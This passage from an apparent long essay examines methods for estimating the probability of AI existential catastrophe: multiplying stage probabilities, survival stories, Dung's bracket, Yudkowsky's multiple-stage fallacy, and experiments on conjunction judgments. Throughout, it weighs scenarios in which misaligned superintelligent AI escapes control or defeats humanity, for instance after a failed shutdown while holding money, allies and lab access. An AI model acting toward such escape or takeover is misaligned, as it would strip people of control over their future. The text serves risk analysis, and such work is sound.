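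Soares expected readers to accuse him of a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, and he conceded that the requirements are correlated because they all depend on how competent humanity turns out to be. A civilisation that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. He concluded that listing more problems could never push his estimate of survival below the probability that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He thought that probability was low, and cited the American government's handling of COVID-19 testing and protective equipment as evidence.

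Some invented numbers show how much the correlation matters. Suppose survival has ten requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the probability of survival is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is highly competent and meets each requirement 95% of the time, and that otherwise it meets each one 45% of the time. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability of survival is 6%, about sixty times as high.

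They also show that Soares's floor strictly holds only if a competent humanity is certain to meet every requirement. If its chance of meeting each one is 95%, the probability of survival falls to about 3.6% with twenty requirements and below 1% with fifty, even though the probability of high competence is still 10%. So the length of the list matters unless competence makes success nearly certain.

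The list has other limits, some of which Soares acknowledged. Some requirements can substitute for others, so a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. People might also avoid the alignment problem altogether, for example by learning to emulate human brains on computers first. A commenter called titotal raised a more serious objection, which is that the argument assumes an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity but doesn't list this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is poor by the standards of what is possible, and that the program AlphaGo Zero had surpassed centuries of human play at Go after about three days of training. That is a reason to expect machines to outperform people in science, but a struggle for control of the world, unlike Go, involves hidden information and has no fixed rules.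 The assumption that the AGI would win should therefore be added to the list and given its own probability.

### Asking how a safe state is reached

Eli Lifland made a related case in his review of Carlsmith's report. He wanted forecasters to think about AI in terms of *win conditions*, as players of strategy board games often do when they look for positions from which they would feel confident of winning. The final goal would be a world with aligned systems and almost no chance of anyone later creating a misaligned one. An intermediate goal might combine an agreement to slow development, weaker aligned systems that watch for dangerous ones, and extensive alignment research. He thought that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how they might reach a win condition, biased risk estimates downward.

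Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a nearly ideal future is too broad a question, because it would bring in the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys systems capable of disempowering humanity is important, and that his report could have emphasized it more.

Lifland accepted that the wider question was harder, but answered that one can ask which states are stable without asking which are ideal. This seems right, and it matters most over long periods. Suppose people reach a state in which the chance of a disastrous release is 1% a year. The chance of at least one in fifty years is then 39%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 5%. A forecaster who asks only whether the first powerful systems cause a catastrophe misses most of that danger.

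### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also begin with survival. They describe four "survival stories", any one of which is enough: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau (a ban on the research), alignment or oversight. Soares instead requires many things to go right together. The two views are compatible, because an analyst can treat Soares's requirements as conditions for the alignment story and still have three other routes to survival.

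For each story, Cappelen and colleagues describe a main obstacle. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, although each country would benefit from continuing to develop AI. Powerful systems may have goals that conflict with ours, since resources are scarce and people plan to control these systems. Oversight would have to become more reliable as systems grew more powerful. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so a delay of several decades would not count as a plateau.

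They use the obstacles to challenge optimists. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of working. The other 20% of futures contain extremely powerful AI, and alignment or oversight must save humanity in at least three-quarters of them to keep the probability of doom below 5%.

The obstacles to the four stories overlap more than this simple method suggests. Cappelen and colleagues call them structurally independent, but also acknowledge that conflict between AI systems and humanity would damage both alignment and oversight. Someone who estimates each story's chance of failing separately and multiplies the four estimates will therefore usually underestimate the probability of doom.

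### A bracket from both ends

*Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a reply by the philosopher Leonard Dung in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, identifies a weakness in each method. The traditional method, which assesses arguments for doom, underestimates the probability of doom if it leaves out some of the ways doom could happen, while the survival method overestimates it if it leaves out some of the ways humanity could survive. Dung's example of an omitted way to survive is a world with many superhuman systems, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. This would not require human oversight.

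Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "anything else" does little to fix the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of scenarios without some idea of what it contains. Broadening the definition of oversight to include the world of rival systems doesn't help either if the person giving the estimate never thought about that world.

In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their result is an upper bound. They were happy to add the world of rival systems as a fifth story, but doubted that they had overestimated the danger by much. They compared the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be surprising if the friend stayed away for some wholly different reason. The comparison slightly favours their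 case, because nobody has experience of surviving superintelligence to draw on in the way people draw on experience of guests missing parties.

Dung proposes using both methods and treating the results as the two ends of a range. Suppose a reader puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% from power-seeking AI and, if that does not happen, at 3% from deliberate misuse. The lower end is 5% plus 3% of the remaining 95%, or about 7.9%. The reader then gives the four survival stories failure probabilities of 70%, 90%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier stories have failed. Their product is 18.9%, so the range runs from about 8% to 19%. Further arguments for doom can raise the lower end, and further survival stories can reduce the upper end.

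The bracket also works as a consistency check. If the reader had given each survival story a 60% chance of working, the upper end would have been 2.6%, which is below the lower end. At least one of the two estimates would then be wrong, and the reader would have to recheck the individual steps to find out which.

### When the bracket fails

Both ends of the range must describe the same event. Carlsmith's 5% concerns a catastrophe by 2070, including one in which people survive but permanently lose power. The survival stories cover thousands of years and exclude a loss of political control that leaves people free in their private lives. Putting Carlsmith's figure at one end and the moderate optimist's 6.25% at the other would produce a narrow but meaningless range.

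The two methods also protect only against omissions. As with Carlsmith's product, overestimating the probabilities of the steps can push the lower end above the true probability, and too much confidence in the survival stories can push the upper end below it. Both mistakes can happen while the lower end stays below the upper end.

Overlooking dependence between the stories is an especially easy way to get the upper end wrong. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) starts with a moderate optimist who gives each story a 50% chance. He points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned, so these methods are unavailable once alignment has failed. If they accounted for half of oversight's chance of working, that chance drops from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. This is an increase of half, though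 Grossi calls it about a third. If another part of oversight's chance depended on a research ban, which by then has also failed, the probability of doom is 10.4%.

These numbers are based on the assumption that the remaining methods of oversight work no better in futures where alignment has failed than in other futures. They also rely on dividing probability equally among unknown options, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. Even so, the supposed upper bound of 6.25% was unreliable. The formula was correct, but the 50% used in it did not take the earlier failures into account.

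Grossi shows that estimating the survival stories nobody has thought of is an unstable way to choose a single figure inside the bracket. One extra story with a 50% chance cuts the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%. If that story turns out to be four separate ones, each with a 50% chance, the figure becomes 0.4%. His conclusion that no sensible number or range is available for the probability of doom goes too far, because unknown ways to survive can only reduce the figure, so the upper end still holds if the known stories have the right probabilities. But his example is a good reason not to report the midpoint as an estimate.

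The bracket is also an unreliable guide to action, because working on one story can change the chances of another. Grossi imagines a ban that dries up research funding and then fails, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling the powerful AI that arrives anyway. Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite case. A safety technology prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past it and destroys humanity. They suggest that anyone choosing a strategy should use the probability of doom *given* that strategy. The reader would then need a separate bracket for each option, and would have to reassess every survival story on the assumption that people had tried that option.

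## Whether multiplying stage probabilities makes estimates too low or too high

Both ends of Dung's range come from multiplying probabilities, a method some people distrust even when the analyst words the steps carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), named the error they suspect the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone commits it by breaking an event into many stages, judging the probability of each one poorly, and multiplying the results into a misleadingly low estimate. If Yudkowsky is right, figures such as Carlsmith's 5% may be low more because of the method than because the danger is small.

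### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. In the extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that he assumed a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

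Trump won the nomination, and Silver came to think the estimate had been bad. The victory alone doesn't show this, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's view that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with him that the lack of a real statistical model was part of the problem. The stage estimates needn't have been far off, since six equal stages give 10% if each has a 68% chance and 15% if each has a 73% chance.

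The most basic error Yudkowsky identifies in the fallacy is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages having succeeded. He suspected that Silver had made this mistake by imagining Trump as he was in 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already won several states.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%. If we keep his 50% for each of the first four stages and use the market's 75% for the last two combined, the estimate rises to 4.7%, three times Silver's original. This comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because his figures for the last two stages assumed only that Trump had passed the earlier ones, while the bettors also knew how he had passed them.

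Even people who know they should condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages tend to adjust too little. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes someone's view of the race much less than watching him win them.

Another error is to ignore alternative ways of reaching the outcome, and so to include stages that aren't necessary for it. Yudkowsky didn't think this error had mattered much in Silver's case.

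The last error is a preference for middling probabilities. The market's 75% estimate in March required about an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and, after that, a better than 90% chance of surviving the convention. A forecaster who had read about overconfidence might well have hesitated to assign 90%. If people avoid high probabilities, anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and a motivated sceptic has a reason to do so. Yudkowsky advised against using the method at all.

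### A correct equation with bad inputs

The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so multiplying stage probabilities cannot itself bias an estimate. Some participants in the debate on LessWrong argue that people go wrong by treating optional stages as required and by choosing probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages.

Proper conditioning can also lower a later probability. Suppose a company has fixed three faults in its AI systems, but only after each had caused trouble. That record makes it less likely that the company will catch a fourth fault in advance. If it had prevented all three from doing any harm, catching the fourth would be more likely.

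Jeff Kaufman defended multiplying stage probabilities in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him, and Yudkowsky had called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied to each charge. A footnote in his original post said that every probability assumed the earlier steps had gone well, so the bankruptcy of the cryonics organisation counted only in futures where society had not collapsed. He saw one main route to revival, through scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and put physical revival below 0.1%. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold before building his model, and would have signed up if the estimate had exceeded it.

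He conceded that it is hard to imagine having absorbed several surprising events, which is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. He also conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman also pointed out that Silver's forecast and his own post were the only two examples Yudkowsky had given, which is too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts. As another example, he said businesses routinely predict how many website visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying those shares. According to Kaufman, such estimates do pretty well, and much better than a single guess at the overall rate.

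Kaufman's website example shows that multiplying stage probabilities works when the inputs are good. A shop can count the people who reach the payment page and see what fraction of them pay, so it measures the conditional probability directly. Forecasters have no such data on what happens once people have built powerful misaligned AI, so they have to imagine that stage. The example is therefore a better reply to Yudkowsky's blanket advice against the method than to the worry about imagined stages.

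### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares made this criticism of Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give answers near 50%, and that *n* steps will then give a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six steps give 1/64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1/8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith wrote a six-step version and a three-step version, and his 5% estimate is close to the geometric mean of those two probabilities.

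With a list of alternatives, the same habit pushes the estimate up. If each of six alternatives has a 50% chance when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that at least one happens is 63/64, or 98%. With three alternatives it is 7/8. Carlsmith had also stated his argument in reverse, as a case for survival, because he thought readers might find it more respectable to give any claim a low probability. Soares was not reassured, because reversing a chain produces a list of alternatives, so reasonable uncertainty favours survival in both versions.

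Carlsmith's figures don't fit the charge very well. If the number of steps had determined his answers, his three-step estimate should have been eight times as high as his six-step estimate, but they were 4.6% and 5.1% respectively. Carlsmith wrote both versions and could have adjusted one to match the other. The reviewers' estimates are stronger evidence against the charge, because Lifland and Thorstad used the same six steps as Carlsmith and reached 30% and 0.00002%.

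Soares also tried the experiment on himself. For the three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-step version he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The result fell, as he predicted, but he chose the numbers off the cuff to the nearest 5%, and raising two of the six by 5 percentage points each would have removed the difference.

His more interesting argument is that the later stages deserve much higher probabilities if the first two happen. The future usually surprises us, so if somebody correctly predicted two stages, the reasoning behind the prediction was probably at least partly right.

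Carlsmith agreed, but replied that every argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation should capture. One example is the claim that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. This claim is a conjunction, so anyone estimating its probability should split it up. Some very specific forecasts about technology are less obvious examples. A rule against long chains would keep such claims from getting the scrutiny they need.

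Where a hidden factor links several stages, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise. In Silver's case it might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner, with some allowance for his winning even if he was not. Some invented figures show what this does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is exceptionally effective and passes each of six stages 90% of the time, and that otherwise he passes each one about 46% of the time. Seen from the start, every stage has a 50% chance. But each success is evidence that he is effective, so the conditional probabilities climb:

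| Stage | Chance of passing, given that he passed the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 80% |

The product is 6.1%, about four times Silver's figure. After four stages, the candidate's chance of winning the nomination is 59% instead of 25%.

For AI, Carlsmith suggested that a fast jump in capabilities, general institutional incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things might link the stages in this way. But Carlsmith saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He also thought that even the simplest case for doom has at least two parts, AI arriving and then everyone dying, and that three premises were too few to count as padding.

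### How much correlation matters

A 2023 LessWrong post tried to determine which of the errors Yudkowsky identified matters most. Its author was 75% confident that the main error is underestimating how strongly the stages depend on one another, and that missed routes matter less than most critics suppose. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and in theory catastrophe might follow from any of them. In practice, if a catastrophe happens, most of the premises are usually true, which is also why Carlsmith made only a small allowance for missed routes.

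The post gives two reasons why conditioning is not enough. The first is that a person's general beliefs shape several estimates at once. Somebody who expects technologies to advance in sudden jumps will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that an AI could take over quickly. Learning that alignment is hard should make a sceptic less confident in gradual progress generally, but the sceptic is likely to change only their estimate for alignment.

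The other reason is that people usually make these estimates in response to someone who disagrees with them. Each stage that comes true is then evidence for the other person's view of the world, even if the estimator cannot see what that view gets right. The author compares this to a trader who has bet against the market on three companies and lost each time. The trader should hesitate before betting against it on a fourth, even if they have learned nothing new about that company.

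A result about *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, supports the second reason. Suppose a simple procedure produces a sequence of statements consistent with what the reasoner accepts. Given that the first *n* are all true, the probability the reasoner assigns to the next one approaches 1 as *n* grows. The theorem describes only the limit, so it doesn't determine how much to update after three of six stages have occurred.

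The author also looked for evidence in the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Six stages make 15 pairs, and for 13 of those pairs, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one stage tended to give a higher probability to the other. If the direction of each correlation were decided by a coin toss, 13 or more of the pairs would show this pattern about 0.4% of the time. But the author warned that readers should put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent. The author had also dropped one reviewer, had filled gaps in Soares's answers by splitting his combined figures evenly, and wondered whether the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

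Another problem is that the calculation compares different people. A pessimist may give high probabilities at every stage and an optimist low ones, even though both have conditioned perfectly. The pattern suggests that people's broad outlooks influence their answers, but it doesn't show that anyone's product is too low. The post's author had often heard that multiplying stages gives low answers in practice, but had found no good evidence for it.

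One commenter argued that if a forecaster's chance of not underestimating each of six stages falls from 90% for the first to 50% for the last, the chance of underestimating none of them is 8%. This argument also multiplies six guessed probabilities, and it leaves out the possibility that an overestimate at one stage offsets an underestimate at another.

### The same error on the pessimists' side

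The *reverse multiple-stage fallacy* is listing many routes to an outcome, overestimating the probability of each, and so getting a total that is far too high. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%, but an analyst who puts each at 5% will get 50%. People usually say that the case for something is disjunctive without writing out the sum, and leave the reader to assume that the total must be large, which makes the error harder to catch.

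An explicit list of routes can expose the mistake, since the probabilities of mutually exclusive routes cannot add up to more than 100%. In a similar example from Kaufman, someone who puts the chance of any war at 50%, of war with Russia at 50% and of war with China at 50% is consistent only if the two wars would always happen together. Multiplying the probabilities in a chain doesn't expose mistakes this way, because the product is always between 0% and 100%.

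Long lists of things that must go right, such as Soares's 2022 list of requirements for survival, raise the same difficulty. In a dialogue on LessWrong, an imaginary pessimist argues that AI systems that behave well while people can still correct them must keep doing so once people cannot. Perhaps two dozen things will change between those two situations, the pessimist says, and nobody solves two dozen problems correctly at the first attempt. An imaginary optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. If the true chance of success is 90%, but somebody divides it into 24 steps and gives each 95%, the product is 29%. Each step would need 99.6% for the product to be 90%, and 99.6% looks wildly overconfident.

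The optimist draws an analogy with programs that generate pictures. A critic could once have listed everything such a program must get right, from hands to birds to pleasing combinations of colour, and concluded that no one would ever build one. The problems turned out to be connected, and the programs exist. But a commenter replied that their developers had many attempts, and nothing terrible happened when a picture came out badly. The pessimist is arguing about a case where the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. That seems a fair reply to the analogy but not to the arithmetic, because the number of attempts doesn't determine whether the 24 steps are really 24 separate chances to fail. In the dialogue, the pessimist calls that question stupid and never answers it.

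### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

The argument resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares claim that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five things that might prevent the catastrophe, giving each a probability that assumed the earlier ones had failed.

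| What prevents the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Alarming incidents lead people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

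The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. He thought Silver's case was different because Trump would very probably pass the remaining stages once he had passed the first three, whereas an AI that had got past the first few obstacles might still fail at the last one.

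Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He granted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that the blogger had avoided the crudest errors, but argued that the blogger had claimed to condition later stages on earlier ones without actually doing so. For example, the blogger's reasons for hope at the third stage include using reinforcement learning to steer an AI's drives, but that stage already assumes such training has failed.

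Harms suggested merging the second and third stages, which would give a 91% chance that people solve alignment one way or another. The merger leaves the product unchanged, but it lets the blogger check whether he would have said 91% if asked directly. If he would have said 80%, his total should be 5.8%.

Harms also objected to taking an "outside view" of each stage, meaning a default figure for cases one knows little about. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about the year 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence that year. Using the same default for every year of a century gives a 63% chance of doom, so the objection applies to careless pessimists as much as to careless optimists.

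As examples of routes the estimate missed, he mentioned people using obedient AI for terrible ends, a gradual loss of human influence, and a single rogue system among many safe ones. The blogger had separately estimated the risk from deliberate misuse at about 8%. The omission therefore matters if readers take 2.6% as the total danger from AI, but it matters less for the narrower question the blogger was answering.

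Harms split the fourth stage into five steps. For a shutdown to save humanity, he wrote, the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must join forces against it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less for good. At 80% each, the chance of all five is about one in three instead of 60%, and putting that figure into the blogger's calculation raises the total to 4.4%. Harms took the 80% from an illustration in the review and was using his opponent's method against him. But the method is no more reliable when Harms uses it. A public frightened enough to fight an AI and win would be much more willing than usual to ban it, so the probability of the last step should be well above 80%.

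Harms preferred to ask only whether people will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if they do. Regrouping the blogger's figures this way changes little. The blogger's probability of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence is 2.9%, or 3.0% if we count a successful shutdown as not building it. Harms thinks that anyone who puts this probability below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. The two men disagree about how hard alignment is, and regrouping the stages will not resolve that disagreement.

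Part of the exchange was also about what a stage meant. The blogger had written about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and Harms criticized RLHF specifically. A commenter pointed out that the blogger had probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that he should have checked and that his criticism was too narrow.

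### Which way middling numbers push an estimate

None of these writers calculated how large the bias from choosing probabilities too close to 50% would be, but a hypothetical example shows its direction. In this example, a chain has six stages with equal true conditional probabilities, and a timid forecaster moves each one halfway towards 50%.

| True probability of each stage | Forecaster's figure | True product | Forecaster's product |
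|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 53% | 12% |
| 70% | 60% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.07% | 0.41% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.006% | 0.18% |

The forecaster's answer is too low when the true probabilities are high, by a factor of four and a half in the top row, and too high when they are low, by a factor of about 29 in the bottom row. The direction of the error depends on the true probabilities, not on multiplication. When a chain mixes high and low probabilities, the errors may nearly cancel. If four stages have a true probability of 90% and two have 20%, the true product is 2.6% and the timid forecaster's is 2.9%.

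Running the test in reverse shows how much timidity an actual estimate could contain. Someone who moves every figure the same fraction of the way towards 50% can report 95% only if that fraction is at most a tenth, because a shift of a tenth turns even 100% into 95%. Carlsmith gave his last step 95%. Undoing a shift of one-tenth in all six of his figures raises their product only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

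The last step is close to a matter of definition, so Carlsmith may have been more willing to give an extreme probability there than elsewhere. If we leave that figure alone, the other five could have been shifted at most two-fifths of the way toward 50%, because undoing a larger shift would raise the 80% he gave to incentives above 100%. Undoing the largest possible shift raises the product to 5.9%. The correction is small because it pushes his figures of 65% and 80% up and his two figures of 40% down. A uniform preference for middling numbers therefore cannot explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Most of it must come from weak conditioning or from a real disagreement about AI.

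For Bentham's Bulldog, the correction lowers the estimate instead of raising it. His chances of failure at the five stages are 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%. If all five were shifted toward 50% by the same proportion, that proportion was at most a fifth, since a larger one would mean the 90% started above 100%. Undoing a shift of a fifth takes his total from 2.6% to 2.1%. Harms may be right that 2.6% is too low, but a shift toward 50% would have made it too high.

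### Checking an estimate for bias

Since the error can run in either direction, an analyst has to check each estimate separately. One check, which Soares recommends, is to write a *conjunctive* case for the opposite outcome as well. Simply negating the original chain won't do, for the reason he gave. In his example, humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%.

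Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three steps. The estimate should therefore include the chance of surviving when at least one step fails. If that adds 20%, the chance of survival rises to 38% and the probability of catastrophe is 62%. Anyone who gets 5% from a chain of steps towards catastrophe and 62% from a chain of steps towards survival has to find which figures caused the discrepancy.

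Comparing a long chain of stages with a shorter one, as Carlsmith did, is a better check if the analyst estimates each merged stage without looking at the product of the probabilities it replaces. Estimates for the shorter chain can also be wrong, because some people commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

It also helps here to imagine, as Carlsmith does, that the early steps have come true. In the blogger's fifth stage, superintelligent systems exist, every attempt to align them has failed, and nobody has shut them down. The blogger thought such an AI might still be unable to carry out the experiments it needed without people noticing. Harms replied that by this point people have already failed to act on whatever they noticed, and that the AI would presumably have money, allies and access to laboratories. The analyst has to consider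 all of this before deciding whether 20% is still a reasonable chance of escape.

A stage probability is an average over the ways the earlier stages could happen, so the analyst should consider several of them. Hot Air's extract shows that Silver expected the Republican Party to go to extraordinary lengths to stop Trump at the last stage. That was reasonable if Trump arrived with a narrow lead, but much less so if he arrived with a majority of the delegates, as he did. Suppose that a candidate who gets that far has an 80% chance of holding a majority, and that he wins the nomination 98% of the time with a majority and half the time without one. His chance at the last stage is then 88%, while Silver's estimate of 50% fits only the case where he has a narrow lead.

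## What experiments show about splitting an event into parts

Yudkowsky objects to multiplying the probabilities of stages on psychological grounds. He claims that people misjudge the stages in a predictable direction, so the product comes out too low. Psychologists have run experiments on compound events since at least the 1960s, but in most of them the experimenter shows people the parts and asks how likely it is that all of them will happen, or that at least one will. These experiments measure how people judge a whole chain or list by intuition, not what an analyst would get by multiplying estimates of the parts.

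### Judging a whole chain or list by intuition

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and one on a series of such events. People overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases their judgement stayed too close to the probability of a single event.

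Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe bets of this kind with bags of red and white marbles.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

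Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, choosing the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by *anchoring*, which means starting from a number at hand (here the 90% or the 10%) and adjusting it too little. The same habit would make people too hopeful about plans, which need every step to succeed, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail in many ways.

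Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured how far people misjudge the probability that several events will all happen. He showed volunteers, mostly students, sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop on black.

| Size of each black sector | True chance of three blacks | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
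| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

The average estimate is nearly three times too high in the top row and about forty times too high in the bottom row. Only 22% of the volunteers always followed the simplest rule, that three blacks cannot be more likely than black on the least likely spinner alone. The results were similar whether the spinners stood for a $100 lottery or for the risks from a landfill, where chemicals must leak, reach someone and make that person ill. In another version, 43 people made up their own events, such as a political event with a 25% chance, and still rated the combination as more likely than its least likely event 42% of the time.

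Fischhoff found the opposite error when people judged the chance that at least one of several events would happen. People thought there was a 67% chance that at least one of twelve separate spinners would stop on black, but their own estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6%.

In the first experiment in Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, more experience with the separate events brought people's estimates of the events occurring together more closely in line with the true probabilities, but the estimates remained too high. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone, which is consistent with averaging the two likelihoods. For example, averaging a 30% chance and a 10% chance gives 20%, which is too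 low for "A or B", which must be at least 30%, and too high for "A and B", which can be at most 10%.

If these habits carry over to AI, someone who reads Carlsmith's six steps as a single story will probably overestimate its probability, and someone who skims Sotala's table of routes will underestimate their combined probability. Neither error is the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's concern is that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate that is too low, whereas the intuitive estimate for Carlsmith's chain would probably be too high.

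### Why a story can seem likelier than its ending

With spinners, people at least know that they are judging a combination. The conjunction fallacy is a cruder mistake, in which people rate a combination as more probable than one of its parts. The best-known demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), where Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and she cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The undergraduates were asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

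Expertise in the subject did not prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and rarely causes partial paralysis. Across all the cases, the physicians ranked a common and a rare symptom together above the rare symptom alone 91% of the time.

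The result most relevant to AI forecasts comes from 115 people at a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. Adding a cause made the outcome seem more than three times as likely, although relations could also have broken down for many other reasons.

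Causal links seem to be a major reason people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age, so that neither fact could help explain the other.

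People might be misreading the question instead of reasoning badly. Hertwig (2008) points out that "and" has several meanings in ordinary language, including that one thing happened after another. "The AI escaped and people lost control" suggests that the escape came first and perhaps caused the loss of control, so some readers may be judging how well the second part follows from the first. Misreading can't explain all the errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken the mention of one symptom to mean that the patient had no others, and 60 said no. When another group chose which of the two statements about Linda to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% still picked the worse bet.

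The size of the effect varies widely. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake in a version where they rated each statement on a scale. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) notes that the fallacy appears in 80% or more of judgements for some events and very rarely for others. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) suggests that people use different strategies in different situations. We therefore cannot use the threefold error from 1982 to correct a forecast about AI.

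Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together, and that the first judgement raises the second. This is rather encouraging for anyone who uses chains, because a stage probability is a judgement of the first kind. An analyst who asks for it directly, and separately for the probability of the cause, puts the question in the form people handle most easily.

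### Missing branches and divided branches

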